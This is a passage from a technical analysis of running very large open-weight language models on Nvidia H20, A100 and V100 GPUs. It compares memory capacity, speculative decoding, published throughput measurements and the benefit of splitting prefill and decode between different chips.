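Liu uses the reversal to explain why companies running similar models have made opposite choices. DeepSeek's own service uses data-parallel attention, while the H20 cluster that Liu studied uses tensor parallelism. Liu argues that the two services probably handle different numbers of users at once, so both choices may be right. The argument is plausible, but Liu doesn't report the number for either service.

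### Fitting the model with FP4 weights

The most direct way to reduce the number of chips is to store weights in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The documentation of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, recommends 16 H20s for the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, an 8-bit format, and eight for a 4-bit version. The FP8 weights would fit in the 768 GB of memory on eight H20s, but they would leave less than 100 GB for overhead and no room to serve users.

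By the capacity formula, eight H20s with all the weights in FP4 would allow about 70 conversations with tensor parallelism, the same as 16 in FP8, because each chip would still hold 42 GB of weights. If the operator keeps 16 chips and converts only the experts to FP4, the limit rises from 70 to about 105 conversations with tensor parallelism, and from 644 to about 1,200 with data-parallel attention.

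Lowering the precision of the weights increases cache capacity most when the weights nearly fill the memory. LMSYS reports how many tokens of cache each 141 GB H20 could hold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts in FP8 and in FP4. Switching to FP4 raised capacity by a factor of 4.5 on 16 chips that used tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between the two servers, but by only 1.7 on 32 chips with expert parallelism. On 16 chips, the FP8 weights take about 100 GB of each chip's memory, so halving them frees several times as much space as the cache had before. On 32 chips, each chip's share of the weights was already much smaller.

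After these and other savings, LMSYS' deployments could hold the following numbers of million-token conversations:

| H20s (141 GB) | Layout | Conversations of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Tensor parallelism | 1 |
| 16 | Tensor parallelism within servers, pipeline between them | 4 |
| 16 | Expert parallelism with data-parallel attention | 32 |
| 32 | Expert parallelism with data-parallel attention | 128 |

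On the same 16 chips, data-parallel attention holds eight times as many conversations. LMSYS reports the same factor at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Duplication would produce this factor if each chip in an eight-chip server kept a copy of the same cache. These figures therefore support Liu's capacity argument on a different model, but they don't test Liu's step times. Doubling the chips from 16 to 32 quadruples the number of conversations, since each chip also holds fewer weights.

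DeepSeek trained V4's experts with FP4 in mind, which limited the loss of accuracy. According to Nvidia, the released model has its experts in FP4 and its other weights in FP8. In LMSYS's test, its H20 version answered 95.5% of 1,000 school-level maths problems correctly, just above the 95% that LMSYS required. That rules out serious damage, but LMSYS didn't run V4-Pro in FP8 for comparison, and easy problems may not reveal small losses on hard ones. Models trained for FP8, such as DeepSeek-R1, are at more risk of losing accuracy when third parties convert them to 4 bits.

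### Shrinking the KV cache

Halving the cache per token doubles capacity, because the capacity formula divides by cache size. Davies and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 needs 762 GB to serve 32 users with long conversations, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 1.4 TB despite having far fewer weights. The difference comes from DeepSeek's compressed cache.

Later models shrink the cache much further. DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and stores most of the result in FP8 instead of a 16-bit format. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as V3.2, or about 7 GB per conversation instead of 70. LMSYS then improved how its software keeps track of the merged entries, which raised capacity by another 2.3 times.

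*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a model with 552 billion main weights, describes a cache of 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3.2's. Several layers share the same cache, and most of it is in FP4. The model also needs a small, fixed amount of memory for each user's most recent tokens. Ignoring that memory, the 40 GB left on Liu's H20s under tensor parallelism would hold more than 5,000 conversations of 8,192 tokens.

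Memory capacity would then no longer be the first limit at that length. On Liu's cluster, the next limit would probably be the network, followed by arithmetic. By a rough calculation that ignores attention, arithmetic would start to take longer than reading the FP8 weights at about 1,300 users. Better cache compression therefore helps every chip, but it also makes the H20's weak arithmetic a limit sooner.

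### What sparse attention relieves

Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the chips read at each step, but not how much they store. In Liu's calculation, it cuts the time spent reading the cache from 9.2 to 2.3 milliseconds per step and halves the arithmetic. The limit stays at 70 users because the chips have to keep the whole cache, since the next token may need entries that this one skipped.

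*Multi-layer Indexer* reports measurements of this limit. Although DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention, the number of requests that fit in the cache fell from 64 at 10,000 tokens each to 13 at 60,000 and six at 120,000. Total output fell from 1,760 tokens a second to 495 and then 316. The chips held roughly 640,000 to 780,000 tokens of conversation in all three cases, consistent with the capacity formula.

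Because sparse attention reads only a small part of the cache at each step, some systems keep the rest in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but plentiful, and fetch entries when the model needs them. Zhu and colleagues built such a system that also stores each entry only once across the chips. With tensor parallelism, it held 9 to 11 times as much distinct cache as an earlier system with the same memory, but peak output rose by a factor of only 1.6 on eight H200s and 1.9 on eight B300s. With data-parallel attention, which had no duplicates to remove, the factors were 1.1 and 1.3. They did not test H20s, which could gain less from the extra users because their arithmetic is slower.

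## What speeds has the H20 reached with very large models?

Engineers at Ant Group have published nearly all the detailed measurements of very large models on H20s. In September 2025 they reported up to 714 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, about a third of what H100s reached in the nearest comparable test. In August 2026 they reported that eight H20s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 271 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 383.7 on eight B300s. Much of the single-user speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

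### DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025

Zhang and colleagues run prefill and decode on separate machines. One server of eight 96 GB H20s reads prompts, using tensor parallelism. A pair of servers writes the answers, with the experts and the users divided among all 16 chips. They kept prefill on one server because spreading it over several delays the first token. They kept the decode group small so that more of the traffic between experts stays on the fast links inside a server and a failed chip interrupts fewer users.

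With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a prefill server processed 16,500 tokens a second and a decode server generated 5,700. Ant Group offers the model at three service levels, with different limits on the time to the first token and the time for each later token.

| Service level | Longest wait for first token (s) | Longest time per token (ms) | Users per decode chip | Output per decode chip (tokens/s) |
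|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 70 | 48 | 714 |
| Pro | 1.5 | 50 | 32 | 675 |
| Max | 1 | 30 | 12 | 423 |

Eight chips at 714 tokens a second each produce about 5,700 in total, so the headline figure is for the slowest level. A Base user gets about 15 tokens a second and a Max user about 35. Serving the Max level reduces output per chip by about 40%.

The 5,700 figure also excludes the servers that read the prompts. Zhang and colleagues run two prefill servers for every two decode servers to stop requests from queueing. Their decode test used answers of 1,536 tokens, so two decode servers at the Base level finish about 7.4 requests a second. The prompts for those requests add up to 30,500 tokens a second, which takes 1.8 prefill servers to read. Half the H20s would therefore be reading prompts, and output averaged over all four servers would be about 2,900 tokens a second each.

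### What the software changes gained

Zhang and colleagues started from a layout that already gave each chip its own users, so their gains come on top of that.

Computing attention in FP8 instead of a 16-bit format made it about 70% faster. Total output rose by 16.9% with 56 users per chip, where attention dominates the work, and by much less in small batches.

The engineers also changed the software so that each chip sends finished results to the others while it is still calculating the rest. This raised speed by 8 to 10% with 20 to 56 users per chip.

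A third gain came from multiplying matrices in smaller blocks. Hopper chips use blocks with a fixed side of 64, and when only a few tokens go to an expert, much of each block is empty. Swapping the roles of the two matrices allowed blocks half that size, which raised output by 8.1% with two users per chip but only about 2% in larger batches, where the blocks were already fuller. Putting experts on the same server when tokens tend to use them together added about 5% over ordinary load balancing.

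If the gains multiply, they raise output in large batches by roughly a third. That is useful to a company with a large fleet, but small next to the effect of the layout. With 32 users per chip, spreading the experts over 32 chips instead of 16 cut output from 675 to 585 tokens a second per chip, because the share of traffic between experts that stayed inside a server fell from half to a quarter. With eight users per chip, the larger group was slightly faster (293 against 278) because each chip had fewer expert weights to read.

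### The gap to the H100

The natural comparison is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025), which ran DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same structure as R1, on a cluster of 12 servers with eight H100s each. Per server, the H100s read 52,300 tokens a second and wrote 22,300, which is 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 figures. Those H100 speeds are for 2,000-token prompts. LMSYS also published results for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, which is closer to the length in Ant Group's test.

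| | H20, 4,096-token prompts | H100, 2,000-token prompts | H100, about 4,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input per prefill server (tokens/s) | 16,500 | 52,300 | 50,302 |
| Output per decode server (tokens/s) | 5,700 | 22,300 | 17,373 |
| Users per decode chip | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Time per token for each user (ms) | 67 | 92 | 59 |
| Chips in a decode group | 16 | 72 | 72 |

At matched prompt lengths, the H100 is about three times as fast as the H20 in both phases. The times per token, calculated from the output and the number of users, are also close enough to compare.

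The writing speed at 4,000 tokens is partly simulated. LMSYS could not yet combine speculative decoding with its layout, so it inserted dummy work to imitate the slowdown and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right. Ant Group's H20s actually ran speculative decoding. The H100 test used more than four times as many chips per decode group, so each chip held fewer weights and had more room for users. Ant Group's software also had four more months of development.

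The H100s were about three times as fast as the H20s at prefill, although their peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. Each prompt token takes about 74 billion operations for the weights alone, so the H20s were using about half of their peak arithmetic speed and the H100s less than a quarter. The H100s had to exchange data across four servers, and some chips sat idle while others processed tokens for the most heavily used experts. When LMSYS simulated a perfect balance between experts, H100 prefill rose to 59,337 tokens a second, which would be 3.6 times the H20 speed.

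The threefold gap in decode is harder to reconcile with the idea that memory bandwidth determines decode speed, because the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. Batch size explains the gap. If we include the arithmetic of attention, scaled from Liu's figures, the H20s used about 40% of their peak arithmetic speed during decode and the H100s about 20%. With 48 users per chip and guesses to check for each, the H20 was well past the point where arithmetic adds little time. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that output levelled off in large batches as arithmetic and communication both reached capacity.

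The H100's lead seems to shrink at high speeds per user. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an independent benchmark published by SemiAnalysis in February 2026, found 74.2 tokens a second per chip when every user gets 50 tokens a second. That is far below the 2,800 per chip behind LMSYS's headline figure, when each user got 11. Ant Group's H20s, with one user per chip, generated 52 tokens a second each. The H100 would then be 1.4 times as fast as the H20, rather than 3 times. The comparison is loose, because SemiAnalysis used prompts about twice as long and the chips that generated the output may have processed the prompts too.

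The speed ratio between two differently tuned systems also depends heavily on software, so it can't be treated as a property of the chips. LMSYS's software changes made the same H100s 5.2 times as fast at decode and up to 3.3 times as fast at prefill. Live services also run slower than such benchmarks. DeepSeek's service processes about 32,200 new prompt tokens a second per server, compared with 62,700 in the company's own test profile.

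### Speculative decoding

A model normally needs one full pass through its weights to generate each token. Speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass. A small "draft" model, which needs much less compute, proposes the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all together, as it would a short prompt, and checks which ones it would have generated. It keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and discards the rest.

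Users lose no quality in principle. If the draft model gives a token probability *d* and the large model gives it probability *t*, the large model accepts the token with probability *t/d*, or always if *t* is at least *d*. A token that the draft model proposes 60% of the time but the large model would choose only 30% of the time is therefore accepted in half the cases. The replacement for a rejected token comes from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. The final text follows exactly the probabilities that the large model would have used alone, as Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, note. They also give the resulting speed as a formula:

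time per token = (time to draft + time to check) ÷ tokens gained per round

If every guess passes with the same probability *p* and the draft model makes *k* guesses, the expected number of tokens per round is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ. With seven guesses, lowering the pass rate from 90% to 75% reduces this from 5.7 tokens to 3.6. Speed falls by more than a third because one wrong guess discards all those after it.

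This suits the H20 when it has few users, because the extra tokens, like extra users in a batch, mostly use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also activate some extra experts, so checking them adds a little time. As the number of users grows, the idle capacity disappears and each wrong guess takes time that could have gone to another user.

Ant Group's R1 tests show both effects. The model's built-in drafter produced 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per round with one guess and 2.9 to 3.3 with three. With one user per chip, going from one guess to three raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 users per chip, extra guesses lowered output from 675 to 554 tokens a second, though Zhang and colleagues list the same settings for both figures, evidently by mistake. The Base and Pro levels therefore make one guess per round, while Max, which has fewer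 users per chip, makes two.

DSpark, which DeepSeek developed with Peking University, improves both the guesses and the choice of how many to check. Some earlier drafters are fast because they produce all their guesses at once, but they choose each guess independently of the others. When "of course" and "no problem" are both likely, such a drafter may propose "of problem". DSpark adds a small step that adjusts each guess to the one before it. It also estimates each guess's chance of being accepted, and checks fewer guesses when the machine is busy.

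Cheng and colleagues report that V4-Pro users in DeepSeek's live service got their text 57 to 78% faster than with the earlier one-guess method, at the same total output. Under moderate load, the system checked roughly four to six tokens per user in each round, and fewer as more people arrived.

The gain from speculative decoding depends heavily on the kind of text. On small test models with seven guesses, DSpark gained 5.6 tokens per round on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on ordinary chat. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) describes a server handling a mix of three kinds of request, where the scheduler chose to check 5.2 tokens per round for school maths problems, 3.8 for difficult chat questions and 2.9 for poetry. A tokens-per-second figure for a speculating system therefore means little unless the kind of text is also given.

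### DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a single user

In an August 2026 LMSYS report, the Ant Group engineers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 2.4 times as many weights as R1. For the single-user tests, they put the whole model on one server of eight 141 GB H20s and used DSpark with seven guesses. They also split its layers evenly across two servers, which is slower for one user but leaves more memory for other users.

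The table shows how long the H20s took to read one prompt (prefill) and how fast they then wrote the answer. 4K is 4,096 tokens and 1M is 1,048,576. Prefill ran on separate servers with 96 GB H20s.

| Prompt length | Reading time, two servers (s) | Reading time, four servers (s) | Writing, one server, with speculation (tokens/s) | Writing, two servers, with speculation (tokens/s) | Writing, two servers, no speculation (tokens/s) |
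|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.57 | 0.69 | 213 | 169 | – |
| 32K | 2.5 | 3.1 | 269 | 163 | 39 |
| 128K | 8.0 | 5.9 | 267 | 148 | 39 |
| 256K | 15.5 | 10.3 | 271 | 174 | 38 |
| 512K | 35.0 | 20.3 | 254 | 157 | 38 |
| 1M | 79.2 | 43.7 | 183 | 150 | 38 |

Speculation made the two-server layout about four times as fast. A round that drafts and checks guesses takes at least as long as a plain step, so the system must have produced at least four tokens per round. That is high, and more than DSpark reached on ordinary chat with small models.

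Prompt length hardly affects writing speed, except at a million tokens on one server. The effect is small because DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention and a compressed cache. On one server, writing was faster with a 256K-token prompt than with a 4K-token one. This is harder to attribute to the hardware, because a longer prompt never gives the chip less to read. Differences in how predictable the answers were would explain it.

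The 383.7 tokens a second on eight B300s comes from LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang*, published a month earlier. LMSYS compares it with the H20's 271 and gets a ratio of 1.42, smaller than even the B300's lead in memory bandwidth. The 271 is the H20's best result across nine prompt lengths. The ratio is 1.8 for 4K-token prompts and would be 2.1 for million-token prompts.

The two tests also differ in ways that could raise or lower the ratio. LMSYS gives about five tokens per round for the B300 run, and its published command for the accompanying timing trace uses 256-token prompts. The H20 run used random prompts of up to a million tokens, and the report gives no tokens-per-round figure for it. If the H20s averaged six tokens per round and the B300s five, easier text would be a good part of the reason the H20's speed looks close to the B300's.

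Even a perfectly matched single-user test would understate the H20's disadvantage, because a fast chip has the least chance to use its speed when serving one user. At five tokens per round and 383.7 tokens a second, a B300 round takes 13 milliseconds. In Liu's single-user estimate, most of a step went to software delays in starting exchanges between chips, which a faster chip does little to shorten. The 1.42 figure is a fair measure of how responsive an H20 can be for one person, but a poor guide to how many people the chip can serve.

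Without speculation, Liu's theoretical ceiling for one user was 205 tokens a second, and V4-Pro reached 38. V4-Pro is a bigger model and the layout is different, but most of the gap probably comes from the kind of delay that the ceiling leaves out.

### Many users and long conversations

For larger numbers of users, the Ant Group engineers divided the experts and users among 16 or 32 of the 141 GB chips. The table gives output per chip on 32 chips. A dash means the conversations did not fit in memory or the engineers reported no result.

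| Prompt length | 1 user per chip (tokens/s) | 4 users | 8 users | 16 users | 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 75 | 236 | 418 | 564 | 703 |
| 64K | 72 | 221 | 386 | 517 | 600 |
| 128K | 70 | 213 | 367 | 488 | – |
| 256K | 70 | 208 | 345 | 458 | – |
| 512K | 68 | 192 | 303 | – | – |
| 1M | 67 | 177 | – | – | – |

For a given number of users, speed falls slowly as prompts get longer. Making the prompt 256 times as long cuts speed by 11% with one user per chip and by 25% with four. With eight users, speed drops 27% between 4K and 512K. The limit on how many users fit, shown by the dashes, matters more. At 4K a chip can serve 32 users and write 703 tokens a second in total, while at a million tokens it can serve only four and writes 177. Long conversations therefore cut the H20's total output to a quarter mainly because fewer of them fit, and only secondarily because each runs slower.

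Across each row, each user's speed falls as more users share a chip. At 4K, a lone user on a chip gets 75 tokens a second, four users get 59 each, 16 get 35 and 32 get 22. Running on 16 chips with 16 users per chip is slightly faster, at 584 tokens a second per chip, or 27.4 milliseconds per token for each user. That is 4,670 tokens a second per server. Ant Group's fastest service level for R1 reached 423 tokens a second per chip at 28 milliseconds per token, so in less than a year the H20's throughput rose 38% at about the same latency, on a much larger model. The gain reflects the 141 GB chips and V4's design as well as better software.

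Speculation speeds up generation less as the batch grows, as the theory predicts. In the two-server layout with 8K prompts, it cut the time per token from 26.4 to 5.8 milliseconds with one user, a factor of 4.5. The factor fell to 3.0 with eight users and 2.1 with 16. Without speculation, going from one user to 16 raised the time per token only from 26.4 to 31.7 milliseconds, so the chips had plenty of spare arithmetic capacity.

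Here the software gains were larger than in 2025. At 4K with 32 users per chip, output on 32 chips rose from 320 to 515 tokens a second with better handling of the older guessing method, then to 592 with DSpark, and to 703 with expert weights stored in FP4 and a more compact cache. With one user per chip, the same three steps gave gains of 21%, 44% and 42%, so the first step helped least instead of most.

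Among the individual changes measured in matched tests, merging two steps of the expert calculation gave a 44% gain because the chip no longer writes out intermediate results and reads them back. Rescoring DSpark's candidates with less computation gave 22.8%, and placing experts according to measured traffic gave 13.5%. These gains can't simply be multiplied, since each comes from a different stage of development.

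Current hardware is much faster than the H20 when serving many users. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* reports 5,266 tokens a second for a B300 with speculation when each user gets 38 tokens a second, and 988 without. The H20's 584 at about the same speed per user is a ninth of the higher figure. The gap in written tokens may be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because the SemiAnalysis total may include the tokens that the chip reads. SemiAnalysis also warns that serving programs apply speculation differently, so even results for the same chip may not be comparable.

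### Reading long prompts

Four servers, or 32 H20s, read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds, while two servers took 79.2 seconds. The extra servers don't help with short prompts, which are too small to keep a long pipeline busy. At 4K tokens, two servers took 0.57 seconds and four took 0.69. Ant Group therefore sends shorter prompts to pairs of servers and long ones to groups of four.

The throughput figures in this test are the prompt length divided by the reading time, so each prompt ran alone. The best rate was 8,450 tokens a second per server, on pairs of servers with 256K-token prompts. With no other requests in the queue, a user of the H20s waits some seconds for the first word after sending a large document, and about 45 seconds after sending a million tokens.

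The engineers went back to tensor parallelism for prefill because the uneven load on experts added more time than expert parallelism saved in communication. Tuning the arithmetic to the token counts experts receive in real traffic cut the wait for the first token by a further 11% at 32K.

### How far to trust the figures

Ant Group tuned and measured these systems itself, and it has an interest in showing that its H20 fleet is useful. It did publish its commands and full tables, including the settings where the H20 did poorly. The tests in both reports used random prompts of fixed length, so they give little evidence of how well speculation works on real questions. The decode speeds come from the server's logs. For R1, the engineers took the median of 100 readings at a steady number of users. For the V4-Pro single-user test, they dropped the highest and lowest 20% of readings and averaged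 the rest. Both methods measure steady running and leave out the queueing and uneven load of a real service.

The maths test of V4-Pro's accuracy was short and used the 16-chip layout with speculation switched on. It didn't cover answers after a very long prompt, where a fault in the cache handling would be most likely to show.

Liu's work allows a rough independent check on the R1 figures. At the Base level, 16 chips serve 768 users and process two tokens per user in each round. Each user gains 1.85 tokens per round, so 714 tokens a second per chip implies a round of about 125 milliseconds. I scaled Liu's minimum times to that load and halved the network time because Ant Group's network is twice as fast. The result is 50 milliseconds if reading, arithmetic and communication overlap perfectly, and 120 if they happen one after another. The reported speed is therefore within what the hardware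 can do, and there may be room for improvement. This estimate is based on one set of component measurements.

Other measurements of very large models on H20s are scarce. ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) used the chip with much smaller models and reported output per unit of cost. The nearest thing to an outside test is *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a results page on the site Haimaker, which ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on one server of eight H20s in October 2025. A single user got 38 tokens a second, close to Ant Group's 43 with one user per chip. With 64 users, the server produced 865 tokens a second, or 108 per chip. Ant Group's R1 system produced 278 per chip with the same eight users on each, although its prompts were 32 times as long. It also spread the weights over twice as many chips, and the two tests may have stored the weights in different formats. An operator who installs standard software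 on a single H20 server would probably get closer to 108 tokens a second per chip.

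## How do A100 and V100 fleets cope, and does pairing unlike chips help?

A fleet of 80 GB A100s can still run the largest open-weight models, but when memory bandwidth limits speed, it generates text about half as fast as the same number of H20s. Holding such a model takes dozens of V100s, and the main serving programs no longer support that chip. A mixed fleet can divide the work, for example by processing prompts (prefill) on one kind of chip and generating answers (decode) on another. This helps only if one chip's speed advantage over the other differs between the two phases. An A100 leads a V100 by about as much in prefill as in decode, so splitting the phases gains almost nothing.

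### What the old chips lack

Unlike the H20, the V100 and A100 have plenty of compute relative to their memory bandwidth. The A100's ridge point in FP16 is 312 ÷ 2.0 = 156 operations per byte, and the V100's is 125 ÷ 0.9 = 139, compared with 74 for the H20 in FP8. The A100 does slightly more operations per second in FP16 than the H20 does in FP8 (312 trillion against 296 trillion), but it has half the H20's memory bandwidth, and the V100 has less than a quarter.

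Neither chip calculates in FP8, the format in which DeepSeek released R1, but an A100 can still store weights in 8 or 4 bits. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* for its TensorRT software lists the RTX 3090, a gaming card from the A100's generation, as able to multiply using weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4), but not in FP8 or FP4. The chip expands the stored weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so the smaller formats halve or quarter the time spent reading weights but don't speed up the arithmetic.

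The V100 also lacks support for BF16, a 16-bit format that developers often use and that covers a much wider range of values than FP16 but with less precision. The same matrix shows no BF16 support even for Turing, the generation after the V100's. V100 owners therefore have to convert BF16 models to FP16, in which very large values can overflow.

### Which software still supports them

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang run on PyTorch, an open-source AI framework, which runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its GPUs. A chip can run this software only if every layer includes code compiled for it. Nvidia numbers its chip generations by "compute capability", which is 7.0 for the V100 and 8.0 for the A100.

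Software support for the V100 has been disappearing, first in Nvidia's own tools and then in software built on them. Nvidia warned programmers that its compiler would stop producing code for chips below compute capability 7.5, which include the V100. PyTorch then removed the V100 from its builds for CUDA 12.8 because newer versions of Nvidia's library of neural-network routines no longer supported the chip, according to *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. V100 owners could still install a version built on the older CUDA 12.6.

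According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), version 2.14 is the last with a ready-made package for the V100. From 2.15, owners must stay on an older version or compile PyTorch themselves. The maintainers will keep one automated check that the source still compiles. They also asked to hear from V100 users in particular, because the V100's generation is the most widely deployed of the three losing support.

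Serving programs have also dropped support for the V100. vLLM's *GPU* installation page for version 0.18.1 still listed the chip, but by June 2026 vLLM required a compute capability of at least 7.5, and the V100's is 7.0. In *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user reported that version 0.20 failed to install on a V100 server and that the build for CUDA 12.6 failed as well. The only reply, from an automated assistant, recommended version 0.18 or older, or newer GPUs. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* for Dynamo, its software for coordinating serving programs across many servers, lists support for the A100's generation and later ones.

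Volunteers maintain modified copies of vLLM that run on the V100. *GooseLLM*, by haohervchb, combines vLLM with attention code written for the V100. Its example commands run 4-bit versions of Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion weights on four V100s, one request at a time. This setup is useful for a laboratory with old hardware, but the models have about a fiftieth as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

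An operator who stays on old software also misses later speed improvements, which can be as large as those LMSYS achieved on H100s. The A100 is in a much better position because PyTorch, vLLM and Dynamo all still support it.

### How many chips a 1.6-trillion-weight model needs

In an 8-bit format, the weights take up 1.6 TB. Fifty 32 GB V100s or twenty 80 GB A100s could hold them with no memory to spare, and a 4-bit format would halve those counts. Liu's figures for H20s imply that software and working memory take about 14 GB per chip. The same overhead would affect the V100 most, taking up almost half its memory. The table applies this overhead to all three chips.

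| | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H20 (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 8-bit weights alone | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Chips for 4-bit weights alone | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| Chips for 8-bit weights with overhead | 89 | 25 | 13 |
| Chips for 4-bit weights with overhead | 45 | 13 | 7 |
| Eight-chip servers for 8-bit weights with overhead | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to read all the 8-bit weights, one server after another (ms) | 222 | 100 | 42 |

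The last row gives the minimum time per token if the operator uses pipeline parallelism between servers and serves enough users that each step needs nearly all the experts. Each V100 server reads 7.2 TB/s, so reading 1.6 TB takes 222 milliseconds, however many servers share the layers. Without speculative decoding, each user would get at most 4.5 tokens a second, compared with 10 on A100s and 24 on H20s. A 4-bit format halves these times. The servers can work on different groups of users at the same time, so total output falls less than each user's speed.

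The operator could instead use tensor parallelism. Ninety-six V100s would read all the weights in about 19 milliseconds, but they would have to combine results across 12 servers many times per token. On Liu's two H20 servers, these exchanges took 4 milliseconds per step. If the exchanges became 6.5 times slower, as Shrestha and colleagues measured across eight servers, they would take 26 milliseconds, longer than reading the weights. V100 servers would probably do worse, since servers of that age tend to have slower networks.

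V100s also can't use data-parallel attention, the layout that serves the most people. In Liu's example with a 671-billion-weight model, each chip needs its own 18 GB copy of the weights outside the experts. That copy and 14 GB of overhead fill a V100's 32 GB, leaving no room for experts or KV cache.

### DeepSeek-R1 on A100s

SGLang's documentation recommends running DeepSeek-R1 on 32 A100s in BF16, 16 in INT8, or eight in a 4-bit format. For FP8, the model's original format, it lists the H100, H800 and H20 but not the A100. A100 owners therefore have to convert the model, either to BF16, which doubles its size, or to INT8 or a 4-bit format, which may reduce its accuracy.

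In all three setups, each A100 holds about 42 GB of weights, because the number of chips is halved each time the bits per weight are halved. Reading the weights therefore takes at least 21 milliseconds per step, twice as long as on 16 H20s. After 14 GB of overhead, each chip has about 24 GB left for the KV cache. Under tensor parallelism, every setup can hold about 42 conversations of 8,192 tokens, compared with 70 on 16 H20s.

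The 32-chip setup uses four times as many chips as the 4-bit one without raising the memory limits on speed or capacity. Its main advantage is accuracy, since BF16 represents the original FP8 weights without loss. With 4-bit weights, R1 can run on one server of eight A100s, which should read the weights as fast as 32 A100s do in BF16.

### Measured speeds of old chips

In *Hetis*, Mo, Liao and colleagues (2025) timed three GPUs on OPT-2.7B, a small model with 2.7 billion weights, running three requests at once for prefill and 25 for decode. The P100 is the generation before the V100.

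| Chip | Memory (GB) | Prefill pass (s) | Decode step (s) | A100's lead in prefill | A100's lead in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 0.060 | 0.0097 | – | – |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 0.147 | 0.0143 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| P100 | 12 | 1.47 | 0.077 | 24.5 | 7.9 |

The older or cheaper chip slows down less in decode than in prefill, as the roofline model predicts. But the P100's slowdown in decode is still nearly eightfold, and most of it comes from the part of each layer that multiplies by weights. In a test with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the P100 took up to 40 times as long as the A100 on that part, while the gap in attention was much narrower. A batch of 25 requires enough arithmetic that a very weak processor slows decode.

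The V100 wasn't in the test, but its datasheet suggests a smaller disadvantage. The A100 has 2.5 times the V100's FP16 speed and 2.2 times its memory bandwidth.

*HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an A100's compute and memory bandwidth prefill uses. Running Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion weights in BF16, the chip reached more than 70% of its peak arithmetic speed on prompts of over 4,000 tokens. At about 4,000 tokens, about 97% of its memory bandwidth was idle. At 70% of peak speed, an A100 needs about 1.2 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt with the 32-billion-weight model.

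The largest model in these tests has 70 billion weights, so speeds for trillion-weight models on A100s or V100s have to be calculated. Real systems usually run much slower than the calculated speeds.

### When does splitting the phases between chips help?

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs high memory bandwidth, so an operator with different chips can run each phase on the kind that suits it. Wei and colleagues describe Splitwise, an early proposal of this kind from 2023, as allowing different GPU generations for the two phases, such as H100s for prefill and H200s for decode. An A100 could handle decode alongside an H100, since it trails the H100 less in bandwidth than in arithmetic.

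The gain from pairing unlike chips depends on how much the faster chip's speed advantage differs between prefill and decode. Suppose an operator owns one A100 and one RTX 3090, and each request takes the A100 one second of prefill and one second of decode. At the speed ratios Mo and colleagues measured, the 3090 needs 2.45 seconds for prefill and 1.47 for decode. If each chip handles whole requests alone, the A100 finishes 0.5 requests a second and the 3090 finishes 0.26, for a total of 0.76.

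If the A100 does all the prefill and the 3090 all the decode, the 3090 limits the pair to 0.68 requests a second, 10% less than without a split. The best arrangement has the A100 do all the prefill and use its spare time to help with decode. The pair then finishes 0.84 requests a second, 11% more than without a split.

The table does the same calculation for other pairs, assuming one chip of each kind, a workload that would take the first chip equal time in both phases, no memory limits and free transfers between chips. A lead below 1 means the first chip is slower in that phase.

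| Pair | First chip's lead in prefill | First chip's lead in decode | Gain from the best split | Basis for the leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and V100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2% | Datasheets, FP16 |
| A100 and P100 | 24.5 | 7.9 | 6% | Mo and colleagues |
| A100 and RTX 3090 | 2.45 | 1.47 | 11% | Mo and colleagues |
| H100 and A100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 13% | Datasheets, FP16 |
| H20 and A100 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 21% | Datasheets, FP8 for the H20 |
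| H100 and H20, small batches | 6.7 | 0.84 | 61% | Datasheets, FP8 |
| H100 and H20, large batches | 3.05 | 3.05 | 0% | DeepSeek tests by LMSYS and Ant Group |

Pairing an A100 with a V100 gains almost nothing, because the V100 is weaker by about the same factor in both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. If an A100 is paired with an H20, the A100 should process the prompts and the H20 should generate the output (decode), because the A100 matches the H20's arithmetic speed but has half its memory bandwidth. This reverses the usual advice to leave decode to the older chip. A fleet of A100s and H20s could gain from splitting the work this way, though this estimate is based on peak speeds.

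The last two rows compare the same two chips and give very different results. With many users per chip, the H20's arithmetic speed limits decode as well as prefill, so the two phases no longer run best on different chips.

### The cost of moving the KV cache

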